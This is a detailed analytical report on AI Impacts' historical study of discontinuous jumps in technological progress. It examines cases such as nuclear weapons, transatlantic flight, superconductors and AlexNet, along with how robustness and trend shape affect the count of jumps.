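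The check matters because the R-7's speed is uncertain. AI Impacts thought the missile averaged at least 5,000 knots and more likely about 10,000. Even the lower speed would put the trend about 250 years ahead.

A large jump was not inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than aeroplanes, they would have reached transatlantic range much later, and aeroplanes might have been equally fast by then. The explanation requires a new technology that improves faster than the record holder, and a threshold that keeps it out of the record until it is well ahead. Grace asked whether this pattern is common but did not try to answer.

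Where these conditions hold, a forecaster may be able to predict the jump. Grace thought someone who followed the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted that delivery times would fall suddenly once rockets were fast enough for intercontinental range. The record for transatlantic payloads would not have helped them predict this, because only piloted aircraft and ships had contributed to it.

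AI Impacts also suggested that the flight produced a jump because aircraft were a fundamentally new way of crossing the ocean, and jumps tend to come from fundamental advances. Another suggestion was that jumps are more likely in metrics that receive little attention. Progress was gradual while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband and became more abrupt in the age of flight, when record crossings seem to have mattered less, but AI Impacts considered this weak evidence for the idea. The threshold explains more, because it accounts for the timing of the jump as well as its size.

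### Two discoveries in physics

Explosives kept improving after the first nuclear weapons. Grace (2015) noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960.

In her 2020 post, Grace listed four features of the weapons that might be related to the jump:

- They use energy from the nuclei of atoms, whereas earlier explosives used chemical energy. The nuclear energy in a given mass is typically far greater, and people have rarely found new forms of energy.
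- The Manhattan Project, the American programme that developed them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. This was presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.
- By the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale.
- They rely on a chain reaction, which requires a minimum quantity of material, the critical mass.

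Money is the most obvious of these explanations, but cause and effect are hard to separate. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists began to think the weapons were plausible in about 1939, and the United States then spent roughly 1% of a year's national income on them over a few years. If the spending caused the jump, a smaller budget might have led to slower, steadier progress. But the expected jump may also have caused the spending, because a government that knows it must pay an enormous sum before it gets any weapon has little reason to pay a small part of it each year.

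AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives some evidence that the late discovery of nuclear weapons left little time for gradual development. Only a few years before the first bombs, physicists generally did not think them possible, so no government had considered the investment and turned it down. Once governments took the idea seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national income.

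When someone adds material to a nuclear pile, it changes very quickly from nearly inert to highly reactive as it reaches critical mass. Grace stressed that this jump within a single device is different from the discontinuity in the history of explosives, which is between the weapons of 1945 and all earlier ones. The need for a critical mass may help to explain why no series of very weak nuclear bombs came first, but the energy released per kilogram has a separate physical cause.

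Nuclear bombs brought a jump in explosive power for a given weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same amount of destruction. AI Impacts suggested that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, such as cost-effectiveness, because people search harder for small improvements there.

The other discovery was in superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists found the first, mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin, or about 4 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the highest such temperature known was 23 kelvin. A 1957 theory explained how superconductors worked, and physicists took it to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin.

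In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at around that limit in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. Its temperature was only 26 years ahead of the trend, which was uneven and which Grace did not consider robust. The material was surprising mainly because earlier record-holders had been metals and alloys, and because the theory seemed to rule it out. A year later a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin. The record had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, so the jump equalled 140 years of progress at that rate.

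More discoveries followed quickly, and the record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. AI Impacts calculated that the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace thought this was a striking example of a new technology bringing a new rate of progress, more than a single jump. She also asked why the least remarkable material in the new family was discovered first. She guessed that the family has many unremarkable materials, and that one becomes famous only if someone finds it before the better ones.

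Both physics cases followed a major change in scientific understanding, but Grace was unsure what to make of this. She estimated that the 20th century had about 70 scientific advances of similar standing, so a few might appear among the ten events even if such advances were not especially likely to cause jumps.

### Importance and timing

Some of the ten events had lasting consequences and others had very few. Many people consider nuclear weapons one of the most important inventions in history, and the second telegraph cable established lasting communication across the Atlantic. The first cable failed within weeks, yet it counts as a larger jump than the second. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure, and the Paris Gun had little military value.

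The superconductor and the George Washington Bridge have the smallest jumps of the ten, but it is hard to argue that either mattered less than the Paris Gun. The wider project gave Grace the impression that how important an innovation is and how abrupt it is are only loosely related.

Nine of the ten events fall between 1858 and 1987, and the pyramid is about 4,500 years older than the rest. Technology has advanced faster in the last two centuries, which may have made jumps more frequent, but the records for this period are also much better. AI Impacts did not search for jumps in transatlantic speed between 1493 and 1841, or in altitude before 1783.

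Jumps also show no clear sign of having become more common within the modern period. Nine events since 1900 produced robust jumps of at least ten years, and seven of them happened by 1960. The figures for recent decades are incomplete, because AI Impacts followed message speed only to 1929 and military payloads only to 1957.

Four of the ten events are jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, though only three of the 38 trends measure that speed. These three trends are not typical of technology in general. In each, a new technology counts only once it can cover a fixed distance, and Grace uses this condition to explain the jumps from the flight and the missile. The three trends also share most of their history, since the same ships once carried passengers, messages and weapons.

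## Which jumps count as robust, and how far that depends on the assumed curve

AI Impacts' ten events are the jumps it measured that were both large and robust. Size could be calculated, but robustness was a judgement. The table combines the totals that AI Impacts and Grace published.

| | Jumps | Events behind them |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps of ten years or more | 88 | 63 |
| Large | 39 | 29 |
| Robust | 20 | 15 |
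| Large and robust | 14 | 10 |

The robustness test removes 68 of the 88 jumps, and the size test removes 49.

### How Grace judged robustness

Grace made these judgements herself and recorded a yes or no in the project's spreadsheet for each jump. She gave less weight to a departure from trend if the earlier data were noisy, sparse, inconsistent or covered only a short period, so a jump in a very ambiguous trend had to be bigger to count as robust.

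AI Impacts describes the robustness test as one researcher's judgement of each jump. She gave no numerical rule, and AI Impacts does not mention a second opinion, so it is unclear how often another researcher would have agreed with her.

The spreadsheet figures suggest that she was consistent. A jump can be put in proportion by dividing its size in years by the length of the period used to measure earlier progress. The George Washington Bridge was 132 years ahead of a trend covering 103 years, which gives a ratio of 1.3. The Eiffel Tower was about 9,400 years ahead in two of the height trends, but those trends covered nearly 11,900 years, so the ratio is only 0.8.

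The ratio is above 1 for all 14 large jumps that Grace accepted as robust, but for only four of the 25 that she rejected. Accepting large jumps only when the ratio is above 1 would therefore have matched 35 of her 39 decisions. This rule would not have worked for the smaller jumps, because she accepted several with ratios well below 1.

AI Impacts also used "robust" in a weaker sense, for the five bridges that counted as jumps under every linear trend it tried. Grace accepted only one of them, the George Washington Bridge, as a clear departure from the trend. She rejected the other four, including Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, which raised the record span from 4,630 to 6,532 feet in 1998. That was a jump of 56 years' progress, but the researchers thought it could plausibly be noise around an unclear trend.

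### Jumps that Grace rejected

Some of the rejected jumps are bigger than most of the accepted ones, and some come from famous inventions. The table lists a selection of the rejected jumps, with a summary of the researchers' reasons for rejecting them.

| Event | Year | Metric | Jump (years) | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | Tallest structure ever built | 9,449 | Little ongoing progress |
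| Balloon flight | 1803 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 1,693 | Sparse data, unclear trend |
| Columbus's second voyage | 1493 | Speed across the Atlantic | 1,465 | Trend too short, nobody trying |
| Meidum Pyramid | 2610 BC | Tallest structure ever built | 1,074 | Old, sparse data |
| Argon flash | 1943 | Light intensity | 995 | Short or sparse trend |
| Singer Building | 1908 | Tallest building ever built | 383 | Little recent progress |
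| Printing press | 15th century | Books produced in a century | 180 | Widely spaced, noisy data |
| V-2 rocket | 1942 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 120 | Another huge jump just before |
| Whitney's cotton gin | 1795 | Cotton ginned per worker per day | 23 | Small jump; sparse, noisy data |

The Eiffel Tower's 9,449 years is the largest figure in the project, but it rests on an average going back to 10,000 BC, which is a poor guide to what engineers in 1889 could do. Structure heights account for 12 of the 25 rejected large jumps, mostly because the earlier record was old or slow.

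Columbus's second voyage is an even clearer case. The researchers had only two earlier speeds for crossing the Atlantic: 2.7 knots from around the year 1000, and 3.3 knots from Columbus's first voyage. His second crossing averaged 5.8 knots. The record had taken almost five centuries to rise by about half a knot, and at that rate the faster crossing a year later represented more than a thousand years of progress. It also counts three times among the 88 jumps, once in each transatlantic trend.

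An argon flash produces a very bright burst of light by sending an explosive shock wave through argon gas. It raised the record for light intensity by a factor of about 45, but the researchers had only four earlier data points, spread over more than 2,300 years. Grace gave more weight to the faster growth that followed. Light intensity had been growing by around 0.5% a year, and over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers.

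The printing press is perhaps the most surprising case that the researchers did not count as robust. Book production in Western Europe rose from about 2.75 million in the 14th century to 17.6 million in the 15th. The researchers treated the earlier growth as exponential and found a jump of 180 years. But the data points at that stage were a hundred years apart, and the same series has earlier jumps of 162 years in the 9th century and 135 years in the 12th. Grace thought a noisy trend with such wide gaps would sometimes be a century ahead of the best guess even if nothing unusual had happened.

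She saw a clearer effect in the rate of growth. AI Impacts calculated that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the press. The rejection therefore means that these data can't separate a sudden jump from the start of faster growth, not that printing made little difference.

Whitney's cotton gin has a different problem, because its jump is only moderate, at 23 years. That figure comes from an improved version of the gin and is based on just two earlier records, from 1747 and 1788. Each of those records looks like a jump of more than a thousand years, but the researchers left both out of the count because they suspected they were missing earlier machines. Grace also noted that American cotton production was growing about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and that people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

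### The five moderate jumps that Grace accepted

Five more events produced jumps that were robust but smaller than a century:

- **HMS Warrior (1860)** was one of the first two warships with armour plating and an iron hull. It was 77 years ahead of the Royal Navy's trend in cargo capacity and 59 years ahead in weight.
- **The Eiffel Tower (1889)** was 54 years ahead in the height of the tallest free-standing structure still in existence.
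- **The Fairey Delta 2 (1956)**, a British jet aircraft, raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, a jump of 19 years.
- **Pellets shot into space (1957)** were 35 years ahead of the altitude trend after one day of travel.
- **The Burj Khalifa (2009)** was 90 years ahead in the height of the tallest building ever built.

The Eiffel Tower appears in both lists because each jump is judged within a single trend. Grace accepted the tower's jump only in the trend where two churches had set records shortly before, which gave some recent progress for comparison. The researchers still called that case a bit questionable because the recent trend had only four points.

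The Burj Khalifa also produced jumps of 32 and 35 years in two trends for free-standing structures. Grace did not accept those, because nobody had broken the record in either trend for 34 years. Among buildings alone, Taipei 101 had set a record five years before the Burj Khalifa.

The researchers had to choose when to measure the pellets' altitude, because it kept increasing after launch and nothing had previously left the Earth and kept going. They chose one day, which Grace called somewhat arbitrary. By then the pellets were 864,000 kilometres away, about 645 times the previous record. Measuring after a week would have added roughly ten years to the jump, assuming the pellets kept a constant speed. Grace thought the important point was that the progress was already clearly abrupt after a day.

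### An accepted case with very little data

The Pyramid of Djoser passed the test even though its trend has only three earlier data points in more than seven thousand years. The spreadsheet separately records whether each jump looks intuitively like a clear and impressive departure from an ongoing trend. The answer is yes for every robust event except the Pyramid of Djoser, 14 of the 15, and the pyramid's entry has the note "old, sparse".

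The same note appears beside the Meidum Pyramid, which Grace rejected. But Djoser's pyramid was almost five times as tall as the previous record, whereas the Meidum Pyramid, at 92 metres, was about one and a half times as tall as Djoser's. Grace also thought it was fairly unclear how the trend should continue after the first pyramid.

The earlier record is also somewhat uncertain. Grace was puzzled by the figure of 13 metres for the Anu Ziggurat, a flat structure in Mesopotamia, because the temple on top looked about as tall as the structure itself. She doubted that this affected the conclusion, and the arithmetic supports her view, since with a previous record of 26 metres the pyramid would still have been about 1,800 years ahead.

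A forgotten building is a more serious possibility, but by the same exponential method it would have to be about 60 metres tall and date from shortly before the pyramid to reduce the jump to less than a century. Including the pyramid is therefore reasonable despite the sparse data, although the figure of 8,510 years has little meaning.

### The ten events under an exponential trend

Changing the assumed shape of the trend is one way to test whether the ten events are robust. The published sizes for the pyramid, the Great Eastern and nuclear weapons are already calculated from exponential trends, and those for the other seven events from linear trends.

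The third column of the table shows those seven recalculated with exponential trends, using the dates and values in the project's spreadsheet. AI Impacts did not publish these recalculated figures. The last two columns are averages from the spreadsheet itself.

| Event | Published jump, linear trend (years) | Jump with an exponential trend (years) | Researchers' weight on the exponential trend | Weighted average, arithmetic (years) | Weighted average, geometric (years) |
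|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph | 2,083 | 203 | 35% | 1,425 | 923 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1,329 | 12 | 35% | 868 | 254 |
| Paris Gun | 227 | 61 | 48% | 147 | 120 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 | 101 | 35% | 264 | 227 |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 54 | 40% | 101 | 92 |
| First intercontinental missile | 524 | 28 | 20% | 425 | 292 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 140 | 33 | 35% | 103 | 85 |

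If every trend is assumed to be exponential, five of the ten events are less than a hundred years ahead of trend, and the flight exceeds that threshold by about a year. All ten would still count as jumps, since even the second telegraph is more than ten years ahead, but the headline count would drop from ten to five.

The obvious reply is that the researchers chose the shape that seemed to fit each trend best, so there is no reason to force an exponential curve onto all of them. They also allowed for being wrong. For each jump, they recorded how much weight they gave to an exponential trend and how much to a linear one, and then averaged the two results. For the George Washington Bridge, the arithmetic average is:

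0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 132 ≈ 101 years

The geometric average multiplies the two figures instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

54^0.4 × 132^0.6 ≈ 92 years

Every event in the table stays above 100 years with the arithmetic average. With the geometric average, only the bridge and the superconductor fall below 100 years, both slightly.

The geometric average is probably the better guide when the two figures are far apart, because one very large number can dominate the arithmetic average. For nuclear weapons, the arithmetic average is 1.5 million years, even though the researchers thought the exponential trend was more likely, and that trend gives about 6,800 years.

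The earlier data give some support to the linear trends for the bridge and the superconductor. The bridge record rose by about 11 feet a year from 1834 to 1869 and about 10 feet a year from 1869 to 1929, whereas an exponential trend would have sped up. The superconductor record grew by about 4.5% a year until 1941 but only a little over 1% a year from 1941 to 1973, so it was not growing at a steady exponential rate either.

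The very low figure for the second telegraph is misleading. Its exponential trend runs from the steamships of 1841 to the first cable in 1858, and almost all the growth comes from the cable. Spreading that one jump over 17 years gives a growth rate of about 24% a year, which nobody had seen. At the ships' exponential rate of about 1.7% a year, the second cable would have been around 250 years ahead of trend.

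An exponential trend is also hard to defend for the missile. It assumes that aircraft carrying military payloads would have kept gaining speed at the rate of 1937 to 1945, when the record doubled in about eight years. At that rate, they would have crossed the Atlantic at about 3,700 knots by 1974, but the fastest piloted crossing that year, by an SR-71 spy plane, averaged 1,569 knots.

The Paris Gun is the most doubtful of the five. The researchers described the earlier altitude trend as fairly straight, but they gave the exponential curve a weight of 48%, which is close to no preference. If they had favoured the exponential curve here, as they generally did in ambiguous cases, the gun would have counted as a moderate jump of about 61 years, and the list would have had nine events.

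### The Great Eastern and a steeper curve

An exponential trend is not always the most cautious choice. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola, a curve that eventually outruns any exponential, described the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's ships well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. If tonnage follows this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line. When that line reaches zero, tonnage becomes infinite, which for the Royal Navy would have happened in about 1869.

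Measured against this type of curve, the Great Eastern's jumps shrink from more than 400 years to 11 years in cargo capacity and 13 in weight. None of the Navy's own ships, including HMS Warrior, has a jump of ten years or more. Those ships account for 19 of the project's 88 jumps, so the choice of curve in one area affects more than a fifth of the total.

However, the hyperbola rises to infinity by 1869, so even an infinitely large ship in 1858 would have been only 11 years early. AI Impacts did not know why ship sizes would follow a hyperbola and noted that they must soon have departed from it. A result of 11 years is therefore weak evidence that the Great Eastern was unremarkable.

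Other ships did not overtake the Great Eastern in length until 1899, in internal volume until 1901 and in passenger capacity until 1913. By those measures it was between 41 and 55 years ahead of its time, much more than the hyperbola suggests but far less than 400 years. The ship was exceptional, but whether its jump was large depends on which curve is extrapolated, and the data do not settle that.

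### Errors in the data

AI Impacts expected many minor errors to remain in the collection, partly because some of the sources were unreliable. Several inconsistencies are still there:

- The case study on ship size lists six jumps in the weight of Royal Navy ships, but the total of 88 includes eight.
- AI Impacts dates the invention of the printing press to 1492, about half a century too late.
- Grace put the growth in light intensity after 1943 at 90% a year, while a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai impacts historic trends in technological progress*, gives 190%. The two figures may describe the same growth, because something that grows by 90% in a year ends it at 190% of its starting value.
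- In one passage, Grace describes HMS Warrior as an earlier ship by Brunel whose jump was not robust. The ship dates from 1860, two years after the Great Eastern, and is among her own robust events. AI Impacts connects its design with Brunel's partner, Russell.

Grace also found that sources disagreed slightly about the names and temperatures of superconductors, and that one graph had an extra record between the first ceramic and YBa2Cu3O7. She did not expect these differences to change the conclusion that the record rose from around 30 to around 90 kelvin in about 1987.

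She limited the time spent on such details because the researchers wanted a rough picture of very large effects, so small mistakes would often make no difference. She suspected that the project had still spent too much time on them. Her reasoning is convincing for nuclear weapons, where any plausible correction leaves a jump of thousands of years, but less convincing near the hundred-year threshold. For example, the Burj Khalifa would have been a large jump if the height record for buildings had previously been rising by 3.0 metres a year instead of 3.4.

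Grace puts the margin of error on the list of ten at three entries either way, which seems reasonable if the researchers mostly chose the right curves for their trends. The Paris Gun, the George Washington Bridge and the superconductor would be the most likely to drop out if the researchers had chosen differently between linear and exponential curves. The Great Eastern would drop out only if ship sizes really followed a hyperbola.

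## Trends in which no clear jump was found

In 18 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, the researchers found no jump of ten years or more, robust or otherwise. These trends belong in the denominator of any base rate, because a list of jumps alone can't show how often jumps occur. The project was already keeping track of such cases when Grace (2015), in *Penicillin and syphilis*, mentioned a new list of things that AI Impacts had investigated as possible examples, alongside its list of actual jumps.

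Some of the 18 trends also concern inventions that people remember as sudden breakthroughs, such as penicillin. The table lists the 11 trends for which AI Impacts had enough data to look for jumps; there was much less data for the other seven.

| Trend | Period | Furthest ahead of trend (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications, bandwidth times distance | 1840–2015 | 10 or less on the chosen curve |
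| Optical fibre, bandwidth times distance | 1975–2000 | 10 or less |
| Capacity of transatlantic cables | 1956–2018 | 10 or less |
| Particle accelerators, three measures | about 80 years | 10 or less |
| Rating of the best chess program | 1984–2018 | 4 |
| Error rate in the ImageNet contest | 2010–2012 | 3 to 6 |
| US deaths from syphilis | 1916–2015 | 5 |
| US cases of syphilis | 1941–2008 | 4 |
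| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 10 or less on one linear trend |

### Long records of steady progress

The longest record in the table covers telecommunications from 1840 to 2015. The metric is the amount of data a link can carry each second multiplied by the distance it can carry the data, because engineers can trade one for the other. Someone had suggested it to AI Impacts as a case of abrupt progress, probably because of optical fibre, which sends signals as light instead of electricity and came into use in the 1970s and 1980s.

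On an ordinary exponential trend, AI Impacts found that fibre was a jump of 27 years, and the next two or three developments could count as jumps too. But the growth rate had itself been rising, and the logarithm of the metric fitted an exponential curve well:

ln(bandwidth × distance) = a × e^(b × year)

Here a and b are constants. No development was more than ten years ahead of this "double exponential" curve, so AI Impacts recorded no jumps.

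That decision is hard to reconcile with how AI Impacts treated British warships. It counted 19 jumps there, even though fitting a hyperbola would have removed them all.

A direct comparison of electrical cable and optical fibre better supports the finding of no clear jump in telecommunications. The most advanced electrical cable system of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second, with about a kilometre between the repeaters that boosted the signal. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits a second over as much as ten kilometres. Multiplying speed by distance gives about 274 for the cable and 450 for the fibre, which is less than a twofold improvement. AI Impacts estimated that a doubling took about six years at the rate of progress of the time, around 11% a year. The 27-year jump appeared because the published chart showed only the main types of system and left out the smaller improvements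 between them.

The capacity of transatlantic cables also grew steadily, even though the cables were copper before 1980 and optical fibre afterwards. Growth sped up between 1996 and 2001, then capacity stagnated for 15 years. AI Impacts suspected that heavy investment during the dot-com boom explained both. The speed-up was not abrupt enough to produce a jump of more than ten years.

Three of the 18 trends concern particle accelerators, which drive particles to very high speeds for experiments. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) covers the energy of the particles, the energy available when they collide, and the Lorentz factor, which measures how much an object's speed alters its time, length and mass. Each followed a single exponential trend without a jump of more than ten years.

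These three results are not independent, because the researchers calculated all three measures from one chart of accelerator performance from a university physics course. One technology's smooth progress therefore counts three times, much as some tall structures count several times among the jumps.

Computer chess has one of the most regular records. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses Elo ratings, which are based on game results, from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the list starts in 1984 with a program rated 1631. AI Impacts took the best rating at the end of each year until 2018 and treated the trend as linear.

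The largest departure from the trend was in 2008, when the best program was four years ahead of it. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead that year, but the association also moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory. The average program on the list gained 120 points at about that time. The jump was also roughly 120 points larger on the Swedish list than on other rating lists, where the hardware had not changed. So better software caused only part of the four-year lead.

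The list is less informative about machines built specially for chess. It covers programs running on standard hardware, so it would not show a jump from a machine like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

### AlexNet and a two-year trend

AlexNet was an image-recognition program based on a convolutional neural network, a kind of network well suited to images. In 2012 it entered the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs label pictures. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other team that year and in the two previous contests got at least 25% wrong.

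AI Impacts measured this improvement in three ways. AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend on the error rate, 4 years ahead on its logarithm, and 6 years ahead on its reciprocal. The researchers thought the last two measures were more likely to follow a steady trend, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

None of the three figures reaches ten years, but the contest had existed for only two years, and AI Impacts called the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". On the simplest measure, a ten-year jump was barely possible. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2%, and the reported lead of 3 years implies that it fell by about 2.4 percentage points in 2011. At that pace, even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only about ten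 years ahead.

A longer history might have given a different result. A similar contest, Pascal VOC, had been running since 2005, and researchers had worked on image classification before that. The ImageNet figures show that AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend, which is weak evidence about whether image recognition progressed smoothly. Image recognition and chess are the only two trends in the project that directly concern AI.

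### Famous inventions without a jump

AI Impacts studied syphilis because it expected penicillin to have caused a jump somewhere, and treating syphilis was apparently one of the drug's main uses. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell rapidly during the 1940s, but AI Impacts found that the most abrupt drop was only five years ahead of the trend. That drop came around 1940, before penicillin was mass-produced. As late as June 1942, there was only enough American penicillin to treat ten patients, and American manufacturers began mass production between 1942 and 1944.

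The researchers found this early decline strange and thought they might have misunderstood something. The only other cause they knew of was a national campaign against syphilis that the US Surgeon General launched in 1938.

Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years. The largest change, in 1944, equaled four years of earlier progress, but the figures began only in 1941. Penicillin may also have affected the numbers by 1943, which would leave no earlier trend for comparison. AI Impacts noted, however, that no yearly fall after penicillin was larger than the rise in cases in 1943, so an abrupt effect would have been hard to distinguish from normal variation.

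The researchers then asked whether penicillin was much better than the treatment it replaced, even if its benefits took time to appear in national figures. That treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of patients who completed it. A 1962 medical review gives a success rate of 85% for penicillin before May 1944 and 60% afterwards, although AI Impacts did not check that the two treatments were judged by the same standard.

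Penicillin's great advantage was that patients could tolerate it. The older treatment took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly all patients could complete the course. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the share of all patients cured rose from less than a quarter to between 60% and 85%.

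That was a large improvement, but AI Impacts doubted that it was large compared with recent progress. Before 1910 the usual treatment for syphilis was mercury, which could take years, killed many patients and did not clearly work. The arsenic drug Salvarsan, a great advance known as the "magic bullet", then replaced it. Penicillin followed within a few decades, so it did not stand out clearly from the trend. AI Impacts had no figures for the full cost of treatment, including side effects and time, and called this conclusion a tentative guess. It looked only at syphilis, so penicillin may have caused a jump in the treatment of other infections.

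Breech-loading rifles had less effect than their reputation suggests, at least on firing rate. Soldiers load them at the rear of the barrel instead of through the muzzle. Someone suggested them to AI Impacts as a possible jump in military strength because they fired quickly and soldiers could use them lying down.

AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) identifies the Ferguson rifle of 1777 as the best candidate for a jump. The rifle fired about six rounds a minute, but well-trained British soldiers could already fire four with a musket. Some revolvers were older than the Ferguson, and revolvers in general seem to have fired at least as fast as breech-loading rifles. The Ferguson was expensive and fragile, and no army made breech-loaders standard until the 1840s. The researchers had too little data to plot a trend, and they did not investigate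 overall military strength, where several advantages together might have produced a jump.

Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per pound, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Grace had suggested in 2015 that energy per dollar was the better measure if the aim was to cause explosions cheaply. AI Impacts compared early nuclear weapons with TNT and ammonium nitrate, and the result was the same whether it used the average cost of a weapon or the cost of making one more.

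This result gives some support to AI Impacts' idea that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, but the other trends do little to confirm it. Three of the project's metrics were meant to measure the overall value of a technology after costs, and the researchers found no jump in any of them. Grace pointed out that these were also particularly hard to measure, so the researchers were more likely to have missed jumps in them.

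### Land speed and the choice of baseline

The land speed record is among the 18 trends with no clear jump only because AI Impacts compared it with one long linear trend. When AI Impacts used several shorter trends instead, it found four jumps, each equal to 12 to 25 years of progress. Counting them would raise the project's total from 88 jumps to 92, and the number of trends with a jump from 20 to 21.

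AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* links all four to vehicles with jet engines. Until 1963, cars whose engines turned their wheels held the record. Jet-powered vehicles then took it, and the rate of progress rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 in 1964–1965.

The slow earlier rate partly reflects a long standstill. A page on the AI Impacts wiki describes a 24-year plateau from 1939, after a 12-year one from 1909. At 1.8 miles per hour a year, a new record counts as a jump if it is only about 20 miles per hour faster than one set a year earlier. From 1898 to 1963, the record rose by roughly 6 miles per hour a year, so a jump from that baseline requires about three times the gain.

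*Spirit of America*, the first jet-powered car to set a record, reached 407 miles per hour in September 1963. That record was not a jump on either view, so someone watching only for jumps would have had no warning of the much faster progress that began with the second jet-powered car the following year.

### Trends with too little data

Grace counted seven trends that she could not classify as linear, exponential or a mixture of the two, usually because data were too hard to find. In most of these, the researchers could do little more than ask whether one particular development was plausibly a jump. None of the seven registered one. She did not list them, but they are probably the seven trends missing from the table:

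- the effectiveness of syphilis treatment
- the full cost of syphilis treatment
- the firing rate of guns
- the cost-effectiveness of explosives
- the cost of ginning cotton relative to its value
- the real price of books
- the pulse delay of light, or how long a material can hold back a pulse.

Book prices seem to have fallen sharply after the invention of the printing press, following a recent rise. But a similar fall had occurred not long before, supposedly when paper replaced parchment, so the later fall was not unusual in the short history available. Grace was too unsure of the figures to draw a firm conclusion.

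Two of the other trends count as having no jump, although AI Impacts left open the possibility of one. It thought Whitney's cotton gin might have been a moderate jump in the cost of ginning, though probably not a large one. The pulse delay of light may have had a large jump in 1994, but the data were not good enough to judge.

The researchers found jumps in 20 of 31 trends. If the other seven were similar, it would be very unlikely for none of them to show a jump, so missing data are a more natural explanation than unusually smooth progress. Grace acknowledged that for some metrics it was clear from the start that any jumps would be hard to find.

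Two of the better-documented trends, ImageNet and syphilis cases, had no more than three years of earlier data, which limits what they can show. The strongest evidence of smooth progress comes from chess, particle accelerators, deaths from syphilis, and the two trends for optical fibre and transatlantic cables. Grace warned that even there the data were probably incomplete and the researchers had usually covered only part of a technology's history, so they may have missed jumps at other times.

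## The share of trends that contained a jump

AI Impacts found at least one jump in 20 of its 38 trends (53%) and a large, robust jump in 12 (32%). The table shows the figures for each type of jump.

| | Any jump | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |
| Average number per trend | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 (37%) | 10 (26%) | 4 (11%) | 2 (5%) |
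| Share of trends with one that also had another | 70% | 67% | 25% | 17% |

More trends had a robust jump than a large one because some of the robust jumps were moderate.

Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jumps and the other 20 averaged 4.4 each, so the overall average of 2.3 doesn't describe a typical trend. Of the 88 jumps, 62 came from 11 trends on three subjects: the heights of structures (25 jumps), the sizes of ships (21) and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (16). The remaining 27 trends had 26 jumps between them.

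The same three subjects raise the overall share of trends with a jump. All eleven of their trends had a jump, and eight had a large and robust one. Among the other 27 trends, nine had a jump (33%) and four had a large and robust one (15%).

### Whether one jump makes another more likely

One of the project's original questions was whether a trend that has jumped once is likely to jump again. The 70% in the last row of the table seems to suggest that it is. When AI Impacts excluded trends that it had not searched enough to find a second jump, the figure rose to 78%.

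Only 20 of the 38 trends had any of the 88 jumps. If the jumps had fallen on the trends at random, about 34 trends would have had at least one, so the jumps are strongly concentrated.

The robust jumps show no such concentration. AI Impacts found that 12 trends had at least one of the 14 large and robust jumps and two had more than one, which is about what we would expect if the jumps had fallen at random. The 20 robust jumps of any size were also distributed close to randomly across trends.

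The concentration therefore comes from the jumps Grace did not accept as robust, and many of these may reflect a poorly fitting curve. If a metric grows faster than the curve researchers use to extrapolate it, successive records will be ahead of the trend. British warships had 19 jumps when measured against an exponential or linear trend and none against a hyperbola.

This doesn't prove that robust jumps are independent of one another, because Grace's method would tend to hide any grouping among them. She was reluctant to accept a second jump soon after a first, because the first had left the trend unclear. She rejected the Meidum Pyramid and the V-2 rocket partly for this reason.

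Jumps seem to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the connection is real, someone who sees a jump should think further fast progress more likely. She called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it. A jump can also look like a change of rate for a while, since the next few points start from a much higher level.

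### Counting by trend, area or event

The 12 trends with large and robust jumps are not independent evidence, because some of them jumped as a result of the same development. The Pyramid of Djoser produced the jumps in three trends, and the Great Eastern produced those in two. The first non-stop Atlantic flight also produced a jump in two trends, although one of these, the military trend, had a second jump from the intercontinental missile.

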